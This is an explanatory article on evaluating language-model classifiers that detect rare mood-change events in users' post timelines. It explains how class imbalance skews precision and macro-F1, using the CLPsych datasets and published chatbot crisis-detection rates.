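# Detecting rare events in user timelines: how class imbalance and macro-F1 can mislead evaluations of language-model classifiers

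## Rare events in a person's timeline and how detection is scored

Rare-event detection in user timelines is a text-classification task. A program reads one person's posts, messages or conversations in chronological order (the person's timeline) and marks the few that matter. Most of the research covered here concerns mental health. The events are changes of mood, and a working detector could help support-forum moderators decide whom to contact first. Many recent systems use a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, and some give it little more than a written instruction and a few examples. Most posts in a timeline are ordinary. This class imbalance, a large difference between the frequencies of the labels, makes detection hard and the usual scores hard to interpret.

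Suppose that a woman writes forty posts on a support forum in two months. Most of them concern her job, her sleep and a noisy neighbour. In post 17, after weeks of mild grumbling, she writes that she no longer sees the point of anything. In post 31 she writes that her sister has moved in and that she woke up happy. These two posts are the events, or positives, and the other 38 are non-events, or negatives. A classifier reads the timeline and raises an alarm at posts 9, 17, 22 and 36. Statisticians arrange the outcome in a table with four cells, the confusion matrix:

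| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 1 true positive (post 17) | 1 false negative (post 31) |
| No event | 3 false positives (posts 9, 22, 36) | 35 true negatives |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 1 of 4, or 0.25. Recall is the share of events that the classifier finds, 1 of 2, or 0.50. The false-positive rate is the share of non-events that raise an alarm, 3 of 38, or about 0.08. F1 joins precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which with TP, FP and FN for true positives, false positives and false negatives is

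$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

and comes to 0.33 in the example. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. A classifier that raised an alarm at every post would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. The ordinary average of those is a respectable-looking 0.53, while F1 is 0.10.

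True negatives affect the false-positive rate but not precision, recall or F1. If the woman had written another thousand posts without an event and the classifier had labelled them all "no event", the false-positive rate would have fallen almost to zero and the other three scores would not have changed. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, has the opposite fault because true negatives dominate it. The classifier in the example is right on 36 of 40 posts, or 90%. A classifier that always answers "no event" is right on 95%, and its precision is undefined because it never predicts an event.

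The two kinds of error also have different consequences. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), describing their own detector in *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026*, note that a false alarm about someone's mental health may lead to an unnecessary intervention, and a miss to a lost chance of support. F1 does not account for this difference. When a task has three or more labels, researchers compute the scores separately for each label, counting that label as positive and all others as negative. They often report macro-F1, the unweighted mean of the labels' F1 scores.

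### Moments of change

*Identifying Moments of Change from Longitudinal User Text* (Tsakalidis, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard version of the task, which defines two kinds of event. A switch is a sudden shift of mood from positive to negative or the reverse. An escalation is a gradual progression from neutral or negative to more negative, or from neutral or positive to more positive. Improvements in mood therefore count as much as declines. In the paper's picture of the annotation screen, a user posts about a useless day and then about getting a job, and the second post is the switch.

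An event can last for several posts. The annotators marked the post where a switch begins or an escalation peaks, and then the whole range of posts in that event. The classification task gives every post in the range the same label, so the number of posts labelled "switch" is larger than the number of separate switches.

Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues (2026) define the task in its strict form in *LiFT*, a study of how to train language models on time-ordered text. The model receives a list of earlier posts with their timestamps, followed by the current post, and outputs one label for the current post. If the text is too long for the model, they drop the oldest posts first. Other groups use much shorter histories. Zhyrko, Lal and colleagues (2026), in *DreamerNLplus*, use the current post and up to five earlier ones, and Hwang and colleagues use only the current post and the one before it.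 Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026), in *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, also give their escalation classifier later posts. This improved its score, but a classifier that needs later posts cannot raise an alarm when the person writes.

The annotators, too, could see later posts, because Tsakalidis, Nanni and their colleagues showed them each whole timeline, along with the comments under every post and the emotion the user had picked for it. Some labels must depend on the later posts, since nobody can know that a post is the peak of an escalation until the following posts turn out milder. A classifier that sees no later posts therefore lacks some of the evidence behind the labels, and some of its errors will come from that rather than from misreading the posts.

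Three annotators labelled every timeline after two training sessions, spending about five minutes on each timeline. All three had degrees in the humanities, and one was a native speaker of English. To measure agreement, Tsakalidis and colleagues took, for each label, the posts to which at least one annotator had given it, and calculated the share on which two annotators or all three agreed. They avoided the usual statistics, Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa, because of class imbalance. These statistics correct for the agreement expected by chance, which is so high when most posts are labelled "none" that the result comes out low even if the annotators agree on most posts.

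| Label | All three agree | At least two agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 89% |
| Escalation | 19% | 50% |
| Switch | 8% | 30% |

Each post's final label is the one chosen by a majority of the three annotators, or "none" if all three differed. The final labels include 885 switches, so a majority agreement of 30% implies that about 2,950 posts had at least one vote for "switch". About 2,000 of those had only one such vote and were not labelled as switches. If a classifier marks one of them as a switch, it is scored as a false positive, even though one of the three trained annotators chose the same label. Some of those single votes may have been right, because the native speaker marked almost twice as many switches as either colleague, largely by noticing very subtle changes. Precision on switches therefore has a ceiling below 1, but its exact value is unknown.

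### The datasets and their event rates

The timelines in the first dataset come from TalkLife, a peer-support network for mental health. The researchers started with 12.3 million posts by 1.1 million users. They looked for points where a user's posting frequency changed and took the seven days on either side. From the stretches with 10 to 150 posts, they drew 500 at random, each from a different user.

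*Overview of the CLPsych 2022 Shared Task* (Tsakalidis, Chim and colleagues, 2022) presents a second set of timelines, from Reddit. CLPsych is a workshop series on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, and a shared task is a contest in which the organisers give many teams the same data and score their predictions. Most of these timelines cover about two months, and many cover the period around posts in a forum for people with suicidal thoughts. The table gives the counts from the two original papers, with each label's share of posts in brackets. The last column is the post-level event rate.

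| Dataset | Timelines | Posts | Switch | Escalation | Either event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TalkLife | 500 | 18,702 | 885 (4.7%) | 2,018 (10.8%) | 2,903 (15.5%) |
| Reddit | 255 | 6,195 | 410 (6.6%) | 981 (15.8%) | 1,391 (22.5%) |

Both rates are presumably higher than they would be in users' full histories, which include quiet months. The TalkLife team chose its way of cutting timelines partly because it gave the highest density of mood changes among the methods they compared, and the Reddit team kept only timelines that looked suitable for the task. Reddit's higher rate may also be partly due to its more lenient labelling rule. It had four annotators and ties went to the rarer label, so two votes out of four could make a post an event, while TalkLife required two out of three. Agreement was no better on Reddit than on TalkLife. Of the Reddit posts with at least one vote for "switch",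 45% had two or more votes, 26% had three or more and 13% had all four. The rate also varies within the Reddit set, where events make up about 21% of the training posts and about 28% of the test posts.

The best classifier that Tsakalidis and colleagues trained, a neural network that reads the timeline as a sequence, reached a precision of 0.397 and a recall of 0.264 on switches. The TalkLife data contains 885 switch posts, so these scores correspond to roughly 234 switches found, 651 missed and 355 false alarms. Only 2% of the posts that were not switches raised a false alarm, but these make up 60% of all alarms.

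Events are far rarer in Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. Ali and colleagues use 9,456 timelines from the forum, containing 48,570 replies. Each timeline covers one author and one topic, and an event is a reply that earns a delta. Their table of statistics lists 0.15 events per timeline, which at 5.14 replies per timeline is 2.9% of replies. The table also lists a "mean event frequency" of 0.15, which a reader might take to mean 15% of replies.

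The lower reading is better supported. The same table gives an average of 34.6 replies between events, which also works out to about 2.9%. It lists a "mean event frequency" of 0.34 for TalkLife and 0.33 for Reddit, but the original labels give 15.5% and 22.5%, so that row cannot be the share of posts. A little doubt remains because the events-per-timeline row matches the known share for Reddit but gives only half of it for TalkLife. If 2.9% is right, the dataset has about 1,400 events, and at least 85% of its timelines contain none.

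*Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest dataset, with 30 users for training and 10 for testing. The task centres on mood changes and the mental states behind them. Switch and escalation are now separate yes-or-no labels, and a post can carry both. We can infer the number of events in the test set from the recalls that teams published. For switches, Ziaei Bideh and colleagues report recalls of 0.381 and 0.714 for two of their systems, and Zhyrko and colleagues report 0.762 and 0.238 for two of theirs. These match 8, 15, 16 and 5 out of 21, which suggests that the test set has 21 switches. The recalls for escalation fit a total of 24 posts in the same way.

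The number of posts in the 2026 test set is less certain. *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's contest, which also had 30 training and 10 test timelines, cut from the Reddit data to a manageable length, with 343 posts for training and 94 for testing. The 2026 data may not be identical, since Hwang and colleagues report approximately 500 training samples. If the ten test users of 2026 wrote about as many posts as those of 2025, more than a fifth of the posts are switches and about a quarter are escalations. Events would then be few in number but not especially rare as a share of posts.

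### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can attempt the task without training on any of these datasets. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt (the text the model receives) contains an instruction, the label definitions and the timeline to be judged. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of labelled examples, called shots. In-context learning means doing a task from such examples without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Fine-tuning instead changes the weights through further training on labelled data.

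Studies define a shot differently. Ali and colleagues compare zero, one and three shots, and each example in their prompts is a short timeline with a label on every post. Their one-shot template for TalkLife has four posts, labelled none, none, switch and escalation. Zhyrko and colleagues use five examples: one with a switch, one with an escalation, one with both, one with neither, and one in which the post is the first in its timeline, so no change is possible. A three-shot prompt in one paper and a five-shot prompt in another may therefore differ in their number of labelled posts by more than the names suggest. Events are also much more common in both papers' prompts than in the TalkLife data.

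In-context learning appeals to researchers in this field mainly because labelled events are scarce. Hwang and colleagues attribute the shortage largely to privacy. TalkLife releases posts only under licence, and the 2022 contest began in a computing environment with no internet connection and no way to copy text out. Annotation is also expensive. Annotators for the 2025 contest had to record the mental states in each post in fine detail. Tseriotou and colleagues found whole timelines too expensive to label this way, so they shortened long ones to 10 to 12 posts.

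Rare events take more work to label. On TalkLife, three people had to read about 21 posts for every one that ended up labeled "switch". Most of that work produces "none" labels, leaving few examples of the events to be detected for training and testing.

Privacy also limits which models researchers can test. Ziaei Bideh and colleagues, Hwang and colleagues, and Ali and colleagues all kept the posts on their own machines and ruled out commercial services. Ali and colleagues used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights). All three teams tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the scores are weak evidence of how the strongest commercial models would do on the same timelines.

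## Why precision falls when events are rare

The datasets described so far have post-level event rates from about 3% to about 25%. A classifier could have the same recall and false-positive rate on all of them, yet its precision could vary greatly, because when events are rarer, there are fewer correct alarms relative to false ones.

### The formula

Take *N* posts, of which a share π are events, and a classifier with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*. It raises π*rN* correct alarms and (1 − π)*fN* false ones. In the precision, *N* cancels:

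$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

For the woman with forty posts, π is 0.05, *r* is 0.5 and *f* is 3/38. The formula gives 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.075), or 0.25, the same precision found by counting her alarms.

Recall depends only on the events and the false-positive rate only on the non-events, so *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) treats both as stable across datasets with different class ratios, and precision as unstable. The table shows how much precision varies for one classifier, with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, on 100,000 posts at four post-level event rates.

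| Event rate | Events | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% | 0.71 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 800 | 4,950 | 14% | 0.24 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% | 0.03 |

In every row, the classifier detects four out of five events and wrongly flags one in twenty ordinary posts. False alarms only double from the top row to the bottom, while correct alarms fall by a factor of 500. A moderator who followed up every alarm would nearly always find an event in the first row, but almost never in the last.

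The same calculation is easier in odds, the ratio of events to non-events. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an alarm is correct are the odds of an event multiplied by *r*/*f*:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

Here *r*/*f* is 16. At an event rate of 1%, the odds of an event are 1 to 99, so the odds that an alarm is correct are 16 to 99, a probability of 14%. Half of this classifier's alarms are correct when the odds of an event are 1 to 16, an event rate of 5.9%, and below that rate most are false.

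Better recall does little to raise precision when events are rare. At an event rate of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 5%, raising recall from 0.8 to 1 would lift precision from 1.6% to 2.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5%, with recall still at 0.8, would lift precision to 14%.

This argument is much older than language models. Doctors know it from screening healthy populations for rare diseases, where "sensitivity" means recall and "positive predictive value" means precision. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test detects 99% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, then among a million people it flags 99 of the 100 who are ill and 9,999 who are not. About 1% of the positive results are correct. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) makes the same argument about computer security. The base-rate fallacy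 is judging an alarm by the quality of the detector alone and ignoring how rare the event is. Because attacks make up a tiny share of what a computer system records, Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited mainly by its ability to suppress false alarms.

### Test sets with extra events

Few researchers test a classifier at the event rate of real use, because labels cost too much. At a post-level rate of 0.1%, annotators would have to read about 100,000 posts to find 100 events. A common solution is to enrich the test set by adding events or leaving out non-events until the two are closer in number. Collot and colleagues consider a balanced set ideal for measuring a classifier's errors but hard to obtain, because removing non-events discards labels already paid for and adding events artificially shifts the distribution of the data.

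An enriched set can still give good estimates of recall and the false-positive rate, but the precision measured on it applies only at that set's event rate. The classifier in the table would have a precision of 94% if it were tested on equal numbers of events and non-events, but in a forum where 1% of posts are events, six out of seven of its alarms would be false.

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, describes the correction as "prevalence scaling", which means multiplying all the counts for one true label by a constant and leaving the counts for the other label unchanged. His example has 25 items of class x and 15 of class y. The classifier labels 20 items as x, and 15 of them are x, so precision on x is 75%. Doubling the number of y items also doubles the number of y items mistaken for x, from 5 to 10, so precision on x falls to 60%. Recall on x stays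 at 60%.

With recall and the false-positive rate from a test set, anyone can put the expected event rate into the precision formula. When a paper gives only its precision and its event rate, the odds are enough:

$$\text{new odds of a correct alarm} = \text{old odds of a correct alarm} \times \frac{\text{new odds of an event}}{\text{old odds of an event}}$$

Tsakalidis and colleagues' best TalkLife classifier had a precision of 0.397 on switches, which made up 4.7% of the posts. The odds that an alarm was correct were therefore 0.66, and the odds that a post was a switch were 0.050. Nobody has published the rate of switches in users' full histories, but if it were 1% (odds of 0.010), the odds of a correct alarm would fall to 0.13 and precision to about 12%.

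Enrichment can also change which classifier looks better. Collot and colleagues compare two automated judges, classifiers that check the output of language models for safety violations. In a test set of 1,000 examples with an event rate of 8.3%, Judge A finds 63 of the 83 violations and raises 133 false alarms, and Judge B finds 47 and raises 69. Prevalence scaling gives their scores at two other rates:

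| Event rate | Precision, A | Precision, B | F1, A | F1, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 8.3% (as tested) | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

B has the better precision at every rate, because its ratio of recall to false-positive rate is higher. A has a much higher F1 when the classes are balanced, but B has the higher F1 when violations are rare. A team that chose by F1 on a balanced test set would therefore pick A, even though B would have the higher F1 if the classifier then had to search for events at a rate of 1%. Collot and colleagues prefer A because they want judges for comparing how often different models misbehave, and balanced accuracy suits that purpose better than F1. Someone who has to answer each alarm might well prefer B.

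### When recall and the false-positive rate do not carry over

All these corrections assume that the classifier will have the same recall and false-positive rate in use as in the test. According to Opitz, this requires class prevalence to be the only important difference between the datasets. That condition holds if the researchers drew events at random from all real events and non-events at random from all real non-events. Enriched test sets often aren't sampled this way.

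The most damaging case is a test set with easy non-events. If researchers take their events from a forum for people with suicidal thoughts and their non-events from forums about cooking and football, a classifier can score well by recognising the subject. In use, it will also have to classify song lyrics, dark jokes, and posts by people mourning a friend or students writing essays about suicide. If such posts make up 2% of real non-events, and the classifier flags half of them but only 0.1% of the rest, its overall false-positive rate is 1.1%, eleven times what the test with easy non-events would show. With a recall of 0.8 and an event rate of 1%, the precision recomputed from the test's false-positive rate would be 89%, while the real precision would be 42%. Applying the formula correctly does not prevent this error, because the test underestimates *f*.

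In some hard cases, whether an alarm is correct also depends on its purpose. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs a classifier on users' conversations to detect possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. When it raises an alarm, users see a banner with links to helplines. An alarm triggered by a novelist's scene about suicide is correct for this classifier, but it would be false for a researcher who wanted to count users at risk.

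Test sets can also understate performance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes tests made of examples chosen because the company's models were likely to handle them badly. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. These tests score the chatbot's replies, not a detector's alarms, but a detector would also look worse than it is if the only non-events in its test set were the most confusing ones.

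Recall can shift as well. If researchers find events by searching for explicit phrases, the test set will lack events that people express indirectly, and measured recall will be too high. A test on events that an earlier detector flagged has a similar flaw, since nobody knows which events that detector missed.

When a classifier reads earlier posts as context, researchers cannot delete ordinary posts to raise the event rate without changing the classifier's input. Instead, they choose timelines, or stretches of timelines, in which events are likely, as the TalkLife team did when it cut its timelines around changes in posting frequency. Ordinary posts from such periods may be moodier, and easier to mistake for a switch, than posts from a quiet month. If so, the false-positive rate over full histories would be lower than in the dataset, and the 12% calculated above would be too pessimistic.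 Checking this would require labelled posts from quiet months.

### Event rates in deployed chatbots

OpenAI's 2025 post also gives the clearest public figures on how rare such events are in a widely used product. The company estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators. It gave similar estimates for signs of psychosis or mania and for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

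These figures date from October 2025 and seem to be the latest. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, contains no new rates. In September, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used the 2025 data to estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT.

Half of all alarms are correct when correct and false alarms are equal in number, that is, when π*r* = (1 − π)*f*. Solving for the false-positive rate gives

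$$f = \frac{\pi r}{1-\pi}$$

which for rare events is almost exactly π*r*. The last column of the table assumes a recall of 0.8.

| Sign | Counted over | Event rate | False-positive rate at which half of alarms are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | weekly users | 0.15% | 0.12% (1 in 830) |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | messages | 0.05% | 0.04% (1 in 2,500) |
| Psychosis or mania | weekly users | 0.07% | 0.056% (1 in 1,800) |
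| Psychosis or mania | messages | 0.01% | 0.008% (1 in 12,500) |
| Emotional attachment | weekly users | 0.15% | 0.12% (1 in 830) |
| Emotional attachment | messages | 0.03% | 0.024% (1 in 4,200) |

The rows for users and for messages need separate detectors or separate thresholds, because false alarms add up over a person's many messages.

The classifier from the first table, with its false-positive rate of 5%, falls far short of all of these. On the Reddit timelines of the 2022 contest, where 22.5% of posts are events, its precision would be 82%. On ChatGPT messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, its precision would be below 1%. A real classifier's error rates would differ between the two because the events differ, but the lower event rate alone is enough to make precision too low to be useful.

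OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the 2025 rate still holds, about 1.35 million of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A user-level detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5% would find 1.08 million of these people and wrongly flag about 45 million others. With the same recall and a false-positive rate of 0.12%, it would wrongly flag about 1.08 million people and still miss 270,000 who are at risk.

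The published rates are also uncertain for the same reason. The share of cases that a classifier flags is π*r* + (1 − π)*f*, the denominator of the precision formula. Collot and colleagues use this expression to show how an imperfect classifier distorts an estimate of prevalence. Suppose a detector with a recall of 0.8 flags 0.15% of users. If it never flags a user wrongly, the true rate is 0.19%. If it wrongly flags one user in a thousand, the true rate is 0.06%, a third as high. In its post, OpenAI gives neither the recall nor the false-positive rate behind its estimates, but it does say that small differences in measurement can have a significant effect on such low numbers and that the estimates may change materially.

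The precision a detector needs depends on what follows an alarm. OpenAI accepts some false positives to achieve useful recall. A helpline banner shown to the wrong person distracts them briefly, so precision of even a few per cent might be acceptable. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026, can alert someone the user has chosen, and a false alarm may frighten that friend or relative and embarrass the user.

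## What macro-F1 measures, and the score of a classifier that finds nothing

Precision and recall for every label make a long table, and researchers who compare many classifiers usually want one number. On imbalanced data they often choose macro-F1, which for *K* labels is

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_{1,k}$$

Opitz surveyed 42 overview papers from five years of SemEval, a series of contests in language processing, and found that macro-F1 was the most frequently used measure. Nearly three quarters of the papers gave no reason for choosing their measure, or gave only a stock phrase such as "as is standard".

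### The case for macro-F1

There is still a good reason to use macro-F1, which is that it gives every label equal weight, whether the label has ten items or ten thousand. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (Binkhonain and Alfayaz, 2025), a study of how well prompted language models classify software requirements, sets out the usual argument. Accuracy favours common labels. Micro-F1 does too, because it pools the counts of all labels before computing F1 and so gives every prediction the same weight. (When each item gets exactly one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy.) Weighted F1 multiplies each label's F1 by the label's frequency, so the most common label still dominates.

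On the TalkLife data, a classifier that answers "none" for every post is right on 84.5% of posts. The best model from Tsakalidis and colleagues is right on about 85.3%, calculated from the recalls they report. That is barely more accurate, even though the model finds a quarter of the switches and almost half of the escalations. Macro-F1 over the three labels is 0.580 for the best model and 0.305 for the constant classifier. Both have an F1 of about 0.92 on "none", so the difference comes from the switches and escalations.

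The classifier for the woman with forty posts has an F1 of 0.33 on events and 0.95 on ordinary posts, so its macro-F1 is 0.64. A classifier that never raised an alarm would have a lower macro-F1, 0.49, but a higher accuracy.

### Dependence on the event rate

Binkhonain and Alfayaz add that macro-F1 "treats all classes equally", and many papers justify it in similar words. It does weight the labels equally in the average. But each F1 in that average contains a precision, and precision depends on how common the other labels are. For two labels, Collot and colleagues write the score in terms of the confusion matrix. With *E* for the number of errors, false alarms and misses together, it is

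$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{TP}{2\,TP + E} + \frac{TN}{2\,TN + E}$$

The table applies this to the classifier from the previous section, which has a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and to one that always answers "no event".

| Event rate (posts) | F1, events | F1, non-events | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1, always "no event" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
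| 1% | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.497 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.503 | 0.500 |

The classifier distinguishes events from ordinary posts equally well in all four rows, yet its macro-F1 falls from 0.87 to 0.50, while the score of the classifier that finds nothing rises. At an event rate of 0.1%, a classifier that catches four in five events scores only 0.003 higher than one that finds nothing.

Macro-F1 also falls less than the F1 for events alone. When the event rate drops from 10% to 1%, the F1 for events drops by two thirds, from 0.71 to 0.24. Macro-F1 drops by just over a quarter, because half of it is the F1 for non-events, which barely changes.

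Changing the class balance can also change which classifier ranks higher. Judge A and Judge B, the two safety classifiers that Collot and colleagues compared, have macro-F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.71 on the test set where 8.3% of examples are violations. If that set were scaled to equal numbers of violations and non-violations, their scores would be 0.81 and 0.74. B therefore ranks higher on the original set and A on the balanced one, and the same is true when they are ranked by F1 for violations.

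Opitz's analysis makes clear which expectations macro-F1 can meet. He defines five properties that people seem to want from a "macro" measure:

| Property | Meaning | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A correct prediction never lowers the score and an error never raises it | Yes |
| Class sensitivity | The score depends on which labels the errors affect | Yes |
| Class decomposability | The score is an unweighted mean of one score per label | Yes |
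| Prevalence invariance | The score stays the same when label frequencies change and error rates within each label do not | No |
| Chance correction | The number of labels alone fixes a ceiling on what guessing can score | Yes |

Macro-F1 lacks the property that "treats all classes equally" most naturally describes. Opitz still sees a plausible reason for its popularity. A label's F1 is twice the number of times the classifier predicts it correctly, divided by the sum of the number of times the classifier predicts it and the number of times it occurs. A high macro-F1 therefore requires correct predictions on every label and predicted frequencies close to the true ones. These are sensible requirements when the dataset's label frequencies resemble those of real use.

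### The constant classifier and other baselines

A classifier that gives every post the commonest label has a recall of 1 on that label. Its precision is *p*, the label's share of posts, because that share of its predictions is correct. F1 on the common label is therefore 2*p*/(1 + *p*). On all other labels the classifier has no true positives, so F1 is zero. Averaging over *K* labels gives

$$\text{macro-F1 (constant)} = \frac{1}{K} \times \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

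As events become rarer, *p* approaches 1 and the score approaches 1/*K*, which is one half for two labels and one third for three. With many labels the score is tiny, so *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) describes the score of a method that always predicts the majority label as "near-zero". That paper uses datasets with many topics, such as Reuters news stories. Readers who expect such a method to score near zero on a yes-or-no task too will mistake 0.49 for moderate skill.

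A classifier that ignores the text and guesses can reach a macro-F1 of at most 1/*K* on a large dataset, where *K* is the number of labels. Suppose it picks label *k* with probability *q*<sub>*k*</sub>, and the label's true share is *p*<sub>*k*</sub>. Its precision on the label is then *p*<sub>*k*</sub> and its recall is *q*<sub>*k*</sub>, so its F1 is their harmonic mean. A harmonic mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, and the ordinary means of *p*<sub>*k*</sub> and *q*<sub>*k*</sub> add up to 1 over all labels, so the average F1 is at most 1/*K*. This is the ceiling in the last row of Opitz's properties, and guessing reaches it only if it picks each label as often as the label occurs. A coin flip picks all labels equally often, so it scores lower on imbalanced data.

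The next table gives these baselines for the three datasets. Change My View has two rows because its event rate is uncertain. The better-supported figure is 2.9% of replies.

| Dataset | Labels | Always "no event" | Guess at true frequencies | Coin flip | Always an event label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change My View, at 2.9% | 2 | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.358 | 0.028 |
| Change My View, at 15% | 2 | 0.459 | 0.500 | 0.430 | 0.130 |
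| TalkLife | 3 | 0.305 | 0.333 | 0.241 | 0.030 (switch), 0.065 (escalation) |
| Reddit | 3 | 0.291 | 0.333 | 0.264 | 0.041 (switch), 0.091 (escalation) |

The TalkLife values are calculated from the share of posts without an event, which is 15,799 of 18,702, or 84.5%. They agree with the baselines that Tsakalidis and colleagues measured, which were 0.305 for the majority classifier and 0.333 for a classifier that guesses each class at its true frequency. In the Reddit data, 4,804 of 6,195 posts, or 77.5%, have no event.

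Real models do get these scores. Tsakalidis and colleagues trained one classifier that borrows a method for spotting new stories in a stream of news. It measures how similar each post is to earlier ones and passes the similarities to a neural network that reads the timeline. Its macro-F1 was 0.305, and its results match the constant classifier's in every column, because it had learned to answer "none". In the study by Ali and colleagues, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and no task-specific training scored 0.292, 0.291 and 0.291 on Reddit with zero, one and three shots. Other mixtures of answers could produce the same scores, but they suggest that this model, too, almost never reported a change of mood.

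The macro-F1 baselines also depend on which labels are averaged, even on the same posts. Merging TalkLife's switches and escalations into a single "event" label would raise the constant classifier's macro-F1 from 0.305 to 0.458, although it would still find no events. Averaging over only the two event labels would give the constant classifier a macro-F1 of zero and lower the best TalkLife model's from 0.58 to 0.41.

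### How a useless classifier can beat a useful one

The asymmetry in the last table has an awkward consequence. A classifier that calls every reply in Change My View an event and a classifier that calls none of them an event are equally uninformative, and macro-F1 gives them 0.03 and 0.49. Classifiers that raise far too many alarms fall somewhere in between. Take 10,000 posts with a post-level event rate of 3%, so 300 events:

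| Classifier | Events found | False alarms | F1, events | F1, non-events | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every post | 300 | 9,700 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Over-eager detector | 270 | 4,850 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| No alarms at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Timid detector | 30 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

The over-eager detector has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.5. Only about 5% of its alarms are correct, so nobody would want to alert a relative based on one. But the posts it flags are between eight and nine times as likely to be events as the posts it doesn't, and a moderator who read only the flagged half of the forum would see nine out of ten events. Even so, its macro-F1 is 0.11 lower than that of the classifier that flags nothing, which gives the moderator no help.

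The detector scores lower because each false alarm reduces both precision on events and recall on non-events, so its 4,850 false alarms lower both F1 scores in the average. The silent classifier makes only 300 errors. At a 3% event rate, a detector with recall of 0.9 scores below the silent classifier if it wrongly flags more than about 29% of ordinary posts.

Macro-F1 can therefore rise because a model has stopped detecting events. Suppose a team rewords the over-eager detector's prompt to tell the model to be more careful, and macro-F1 goes from 0.38 to 0.49. The team reports an improvement of 11 points, but the score alone doesn't show whether the model now recognises events better or never reports one.

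A milder version of this has happened in practice. Ali and colleagues' training method raised the macro-F1 of their smallest model by 0.10 on average over 15 combinations of dataset and number of shots, while its F1 on the rarest label fell by 0.12. They acknowledge that gains in macro-F1 do not always come with gains on the rare classes.

### Recovering the F1 of the rare label

For two labels, a reader can undo much of the averaging. If *M* is the reported macro-F1, then

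$$F_{1,\text{rare}} = 2M - F_{1,\text{common}} \geq 2M - 1$$

because F1 on the common label cannot exceed 1. When events are rare and the classifier isn't over-eager, F1 on the common label is close to 1, and the lower limit is also a good estimate.

On Change My View, the models Ali and colleagues trained reached macro-F1 scores of up to 0.62 and 0.74, depending on the model. With those scores, F1 on replies that changed someone's mind must be at least 0.24 and 0.48. If we know the event rate, we can narrow the range further, because a classifier with a given F1 on events can make only a limited number of errors on the other replies.

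| Reported macro-F1 | 2*M* − 1 | F1 on events, if 2.9% are events | F1 on events, if 15% are events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.25 to 0.31 | 0.31 to 0.48 |
| 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.53 to 0.61 |

At an event rate of 2.9%, a macro-F1 of 0.62 means an F1 of only about 0.25 to 0.31 on events, the replies the task is about, even though 0.62 sounds like a model that gets most things right. A macro-F1 of 0.74 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.5 on events, which is a good result for events this rare but much lower than 0.74 suggests. The two models differ by 0.12 in macro-F1 and by about twice that in F1 on events.

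Macro-F1 does not separate precision from recall. When events make up 2.9% of the data, a score of 0.62 could come from a classifier that finds one event in seven and raises no false alarms (the lower end of the range), or from one that finds every event but raises more than four false alarms for each correct one (the upper end). Someone choosing a detector would see these as very different classifiers.

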